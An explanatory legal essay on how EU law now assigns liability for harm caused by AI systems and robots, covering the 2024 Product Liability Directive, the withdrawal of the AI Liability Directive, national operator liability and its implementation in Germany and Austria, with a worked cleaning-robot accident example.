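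## Which party does EU law hold liable now?

EU law now places liability mainly on the producer. On 28 September 2022 the European Commission proposed two directives on liability and dropped Parliament's plan for strict operator liability. One proposal became the 2024 Product Liability Directive. The other, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped victims bring fault-based claims over AI, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. Operators' liability therefore still depends on national law.

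Wagner (2022), in *Liability Rules for the Digital Age*, welcomed the rejection of strict operator liability "emphatically and without reservations". He compared the user of a self-driving car to a bus passenger, who does not pay when the bus hits someone. He answered the objection that only owners can decide to drive less by arguing that a manufacturer can make the price of a car depend on how intensively the owner uses it, as motor insurers already do. This could work for a carmaker that stays connected to its cars and bills by the kilometre, but not for a company that sells a robot for a single payment.

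Wagner called the proposed Product Liability Directive "a great leap forward" that could become a worldwide benchmark. He doubted that the AI Liability Directive was needed. It relied on duties in the AI Act that fall mainly on the companies that develop AI systems, and product liability already covers those companies.

### Manufacturers, software and harm

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes the manufacturer, its term for the producer, the main liable party. Software is a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. If a robot maker builds another firm's defective vision software into its robots, a victim can claim the full amount from either company. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative.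 If neither exists, she can sue the company that stores and ships the product. A distributor is liable only if it fails to name one of these parties, or its own supplier, within a month of her request.

A company that only uses a product is not on this list. It becomes a manufacturer if it builds the product for its own use or puts its own name on it. It can also become one by substantially modifying the product without the original manufacturer's consent. A carmaker that runs its own fleet of self-driving cars is therefore liable as a manufacturer, but only for defects.

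The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The 2022 draft mentioned this exemption only in the preamble. Wagner asked for an explicit rule, and the final text contains one. The directive also does not treat information as a product. Wagner (2026), in *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, concludes that the directive does not cover a chatbot's grossly wrong medical advice, even if it damages someone's health. He supports this limit because a test of product safety is badly suited to weighing freedom of information against other rights.

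The directive covers death, personal injury, medically recognised psychological harm and the loss of private data. It also covers property damage, unless the owner uses the property only for work. Wagner calls the result absurd because, if a defective product causes a pile-up, the owner of a private car can claim under these rules but the owner of a delivery van cannot. The directive does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination, so the bank customer in Wendehorst's example would still receive nothing from the software's producer.

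### Updates and the backend operator

Under the 2024 directive, a manufacturer remains responsible for a product after its release while it controls the product, including any period when it can supply updates. It cannot escape liability by showing that a defect arose after the sale if the cause was an update or a connected digital service under its control. The same applies if it failed to supply an update needed for safety, although the directive does not oblige anyone to provide updates. The manufacturer is not responsible for a missing update that it supplied but the owner did not install.

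Wagner read the proposed version of this rule narrowly. He thought courts should apply the later date only to the updated software and judge unchanged hardware by the standards that applied when the product was sold. Otherwise, a producer that sent out a small software fix might be liable for brakes that were adequate five years earlier.

These rules cover most of the companies that the expert group and Parliament called backend operators. For instance, a carmaker that supplies its cars with live traffic data is liable if a defect in that service causes an accident. If another company supplies the data with the carmaker's consent, both can be liable. The EU thus accepted that a producer's control can continue after the sale. But the directive requires a defect, whereas the expert group would have made a backend operator with greater control strictly liable, even without a defect.

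The directive also covers some backend operators that did not make the original product. A firm that takes over the updates from a bankrupt robot maker, for example, is the manufacturer of its own software and is liable if an update is defective. Liability is less clear if the firm provides only a data service, because the directive does not apply to services as such. Wendehorst told the Bundestag in April 2026 that the definition of the manufacturer's control is one of the directive's weak points. The definition leaves unclear, for example, whether a producer can end its control simply by shutting down its update service.

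### Proof of a defect

The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, although the directive makes a defect easier to prove. The preamble uses the term "no-fault liability", but this is not strict liability in Wendehorst's narrow sense. If a robot is as safe as people are entitled to expect and still breaks someone's hip, its producer owes nothing.

Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the defendant must disclose the relevant evidence it holds. A court can require the defendant to compile documents for the case and present them in an understandable form. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. At the Bundestag hearing, Julian Kulaga of the German Chamber of Industry and Commerce warned that a competitor might secretly finance a claim to obtain a company's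 algorithms. The directive does not regulate disclosure by third parties, so a victim who sues only the producer may depend on national law to obtain the operator's records.

A court must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose evidence or if the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage. The European Parliament and Council give the example of a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. The court must also presume a defect if the product breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. Wagner finds this contradictory, because another article already treats a product that lacks legally required safety as defective, which leaves nothing to presume. He expects the Court of Justice of the EU to resolve the contradiction.

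Claimants who still face excessive difficulties after disclosure, for example because the product uses machine learning, need to show only that a defect is likely, or that it is a likely cause of the damage. They do not have to explain how the AI works. This is more demanding than Wendehorst's proposal, which would have removed the need to prove a defect. The directive does not define "likely", so courts that normally require near certainty will have to decide how far to lower their standard.

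The defendant can rebut all these presumptions, but Rupert Bellinghausen, a lawyer who represents companies, told the Bundestag that this may be very hard. His example was an artificial hip that fails in a patient who has run marathons. The objection has some force in cases like this, where the victim's own use may have damaged the product, but much less when the victim is a passer-by who never touched it.

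### Undiscoverable defects

The 2024 directive keeps the defence for defects that nobody could have discovered. Under its preamble, however, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable" for the resulting harm, which makes the defence less useful to makers of learning systems. The defence contains no exception for AI, so courts will have to reconcile it with the preamble.

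Member states may keep existing rules that exclude the defence, or exclude it for specific types of product if the public interest justifies this. Wagner advised Germany to keep the defence because he knew of no case there in 40 years in which a producer had used it successfully. That record suggests the defence does little harm with conventional products, but it is weak evidence about learning systems. The consumer federation vzbv wanted a compensation fund for people who lose a claim because of the defence.

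### The withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive

The AI Liability Directive would have left the conditions for fault liability to national law and changed only the rules of evidence. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems suspected of causing damage, and would have applied a rebuttable presumption of causality. A customer rejected by a bank's scoring software, for example, would have benefited only if the bank had carelessly ignored its duties when using the software, because the rules would have made it easier to link that failure to the software's decision.

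Parliament suspended its work on the proposal until the EU had adopted the AI Act. In September 2024 a study by Parliament's research service recommended widening the proposal to cover general-purpose AI and other software. It also discussed combining fault liability with strict liability, and suggested replacing the proposed directive with a regulation, which would apply directly in every member state.

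The Commission announced on 11 February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, less than two weeks after the legal affairs committee held a hearing on it. Axel Voss, who was again in charge of the file, had planned to publish a draft report in June. In May the committee on the internal market and consumer protection called the proposal premature and unnecessary and asked the legal affairs committee to propose its rejection. The legal affairs committee declined to challenge the withdrawal, which became official on 6 October 2025.

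*Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* appeared in July 2025, between the announcement and the formal withdrawal. The study again recommended strict liability for a single operator of each high-risk system, partly to prevent national laws from diverging. The Commission does not appear to have taken up this recommendation or proposed any other law on AI liability since.

Wagner thought the Commission was right to abandon the AI Liability Directive, but Wendehorst points to a gap this left. The European Law Institute had wanted the Product Liability Directive to include liability for breaches of product safety duties. According to Wendehorst, the EU left this out partly to avoid making the AI Liability Directive redundant. It then withdrew that directive, so national courts must decide whether a company that breaches the AI Act owes damages for fault.

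### National rules for operators

The 2024 directive prevents member states from adopting stricter or more lenient rules on liability for defective products, but it still allows claims on other grounds. A country can therefore keep or introduce strict liability for operators. Germany's strict liability for vehicle keepers, for example, continues alongside the directive. Wagner notes that a 2021 act on autonomous driving removed any doubt that this liability covers self-driving cars.

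Germany has continued to develop such rules. According to Hausding (2026), in *Regelung für Schadensersatzansprüche bei Unfällen mit E-Rollern*, a government bill extended keeper liability to e-scooters, and the Bundestag scheduled its vote for 9 July 2026. The SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Neue Haftungsregeln für E-Scooter* announced that the bill had been adopted.

The directive may also help keepers and their insurers recover what they pay. If national law or a contract transfers the victim's claim to an insurer, the insurer can bring that claim under the directive, demand evidence from the manufacturer and rely on the same presumptions as the victim.

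### Germany and Austria

Member states must apply the directive by 9 December 2026. Germany will do so through a new Product Liability Act, which the Bundestag passed on 8 October, the date that *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026) had given for the vote. The act appeared in the Federal Law Gazette on 27 October, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

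Austria will probably miss the deadline. Its justice ministry's draft reached parliament only on 23 October, and the consultation ended on 12 November. Januschewsky found no government bill by 4 December. A directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies, so an Austrian victim could not sue a producer directly under it, but Austrian courts would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible.

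The new rules also apply only to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, as corrected in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026). The 1985 rules will therefore govern accidents with older robots for years. A substantial software update might bring an older robot under the new rules, because the directive treats a substantially modified product as new, but no court has decided this yet.

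### The cleaning robot under the new rules

Suppose the robot in the square came onto the German market in 2027. The directive covers the woman's broken hip, so her claim against the producer depends on proof of a defect. Witnesses who saw the robot turn into her should be enough to make the claim plausible. The producer would then have to disclose relevant material such as its test results and its records of similar accidents.

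Her best argument would be that a cleaning robot that suddenly turns and hits a passer-by has obviously malfunctioned. The producer might reply that the robot was avoiding a child. If the court did not find the malfunction obvious, she could argue that machine learning made the defect excessively difficult to prove. She would then have to show only that a defect was likely. The unexplained turn would be good evidence, especially if other robots of that model had done the same.

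The producer could not blame a faulty update it had supplied the night before. Nor would faulty data from another company reduce its liability if the robot itself was defective. It could still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, but it would struggle to prove this if its engineers could not say what the defect was. The woman would probably win, though that would depend on how the court applied the presumptions.

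Her claim against the cleaning company would be much weaker. The company did not make or modify the robot, so the directive does not apply to it. She could not show fault either, and the AI Liability Directive would not have changed that. German keeper liability would probably not help her, because the Road Traffic Act exempts most vehicles that cannot exceed 20 kilometres an hour. But in France she could probably claim from the company as the robot's keeper.
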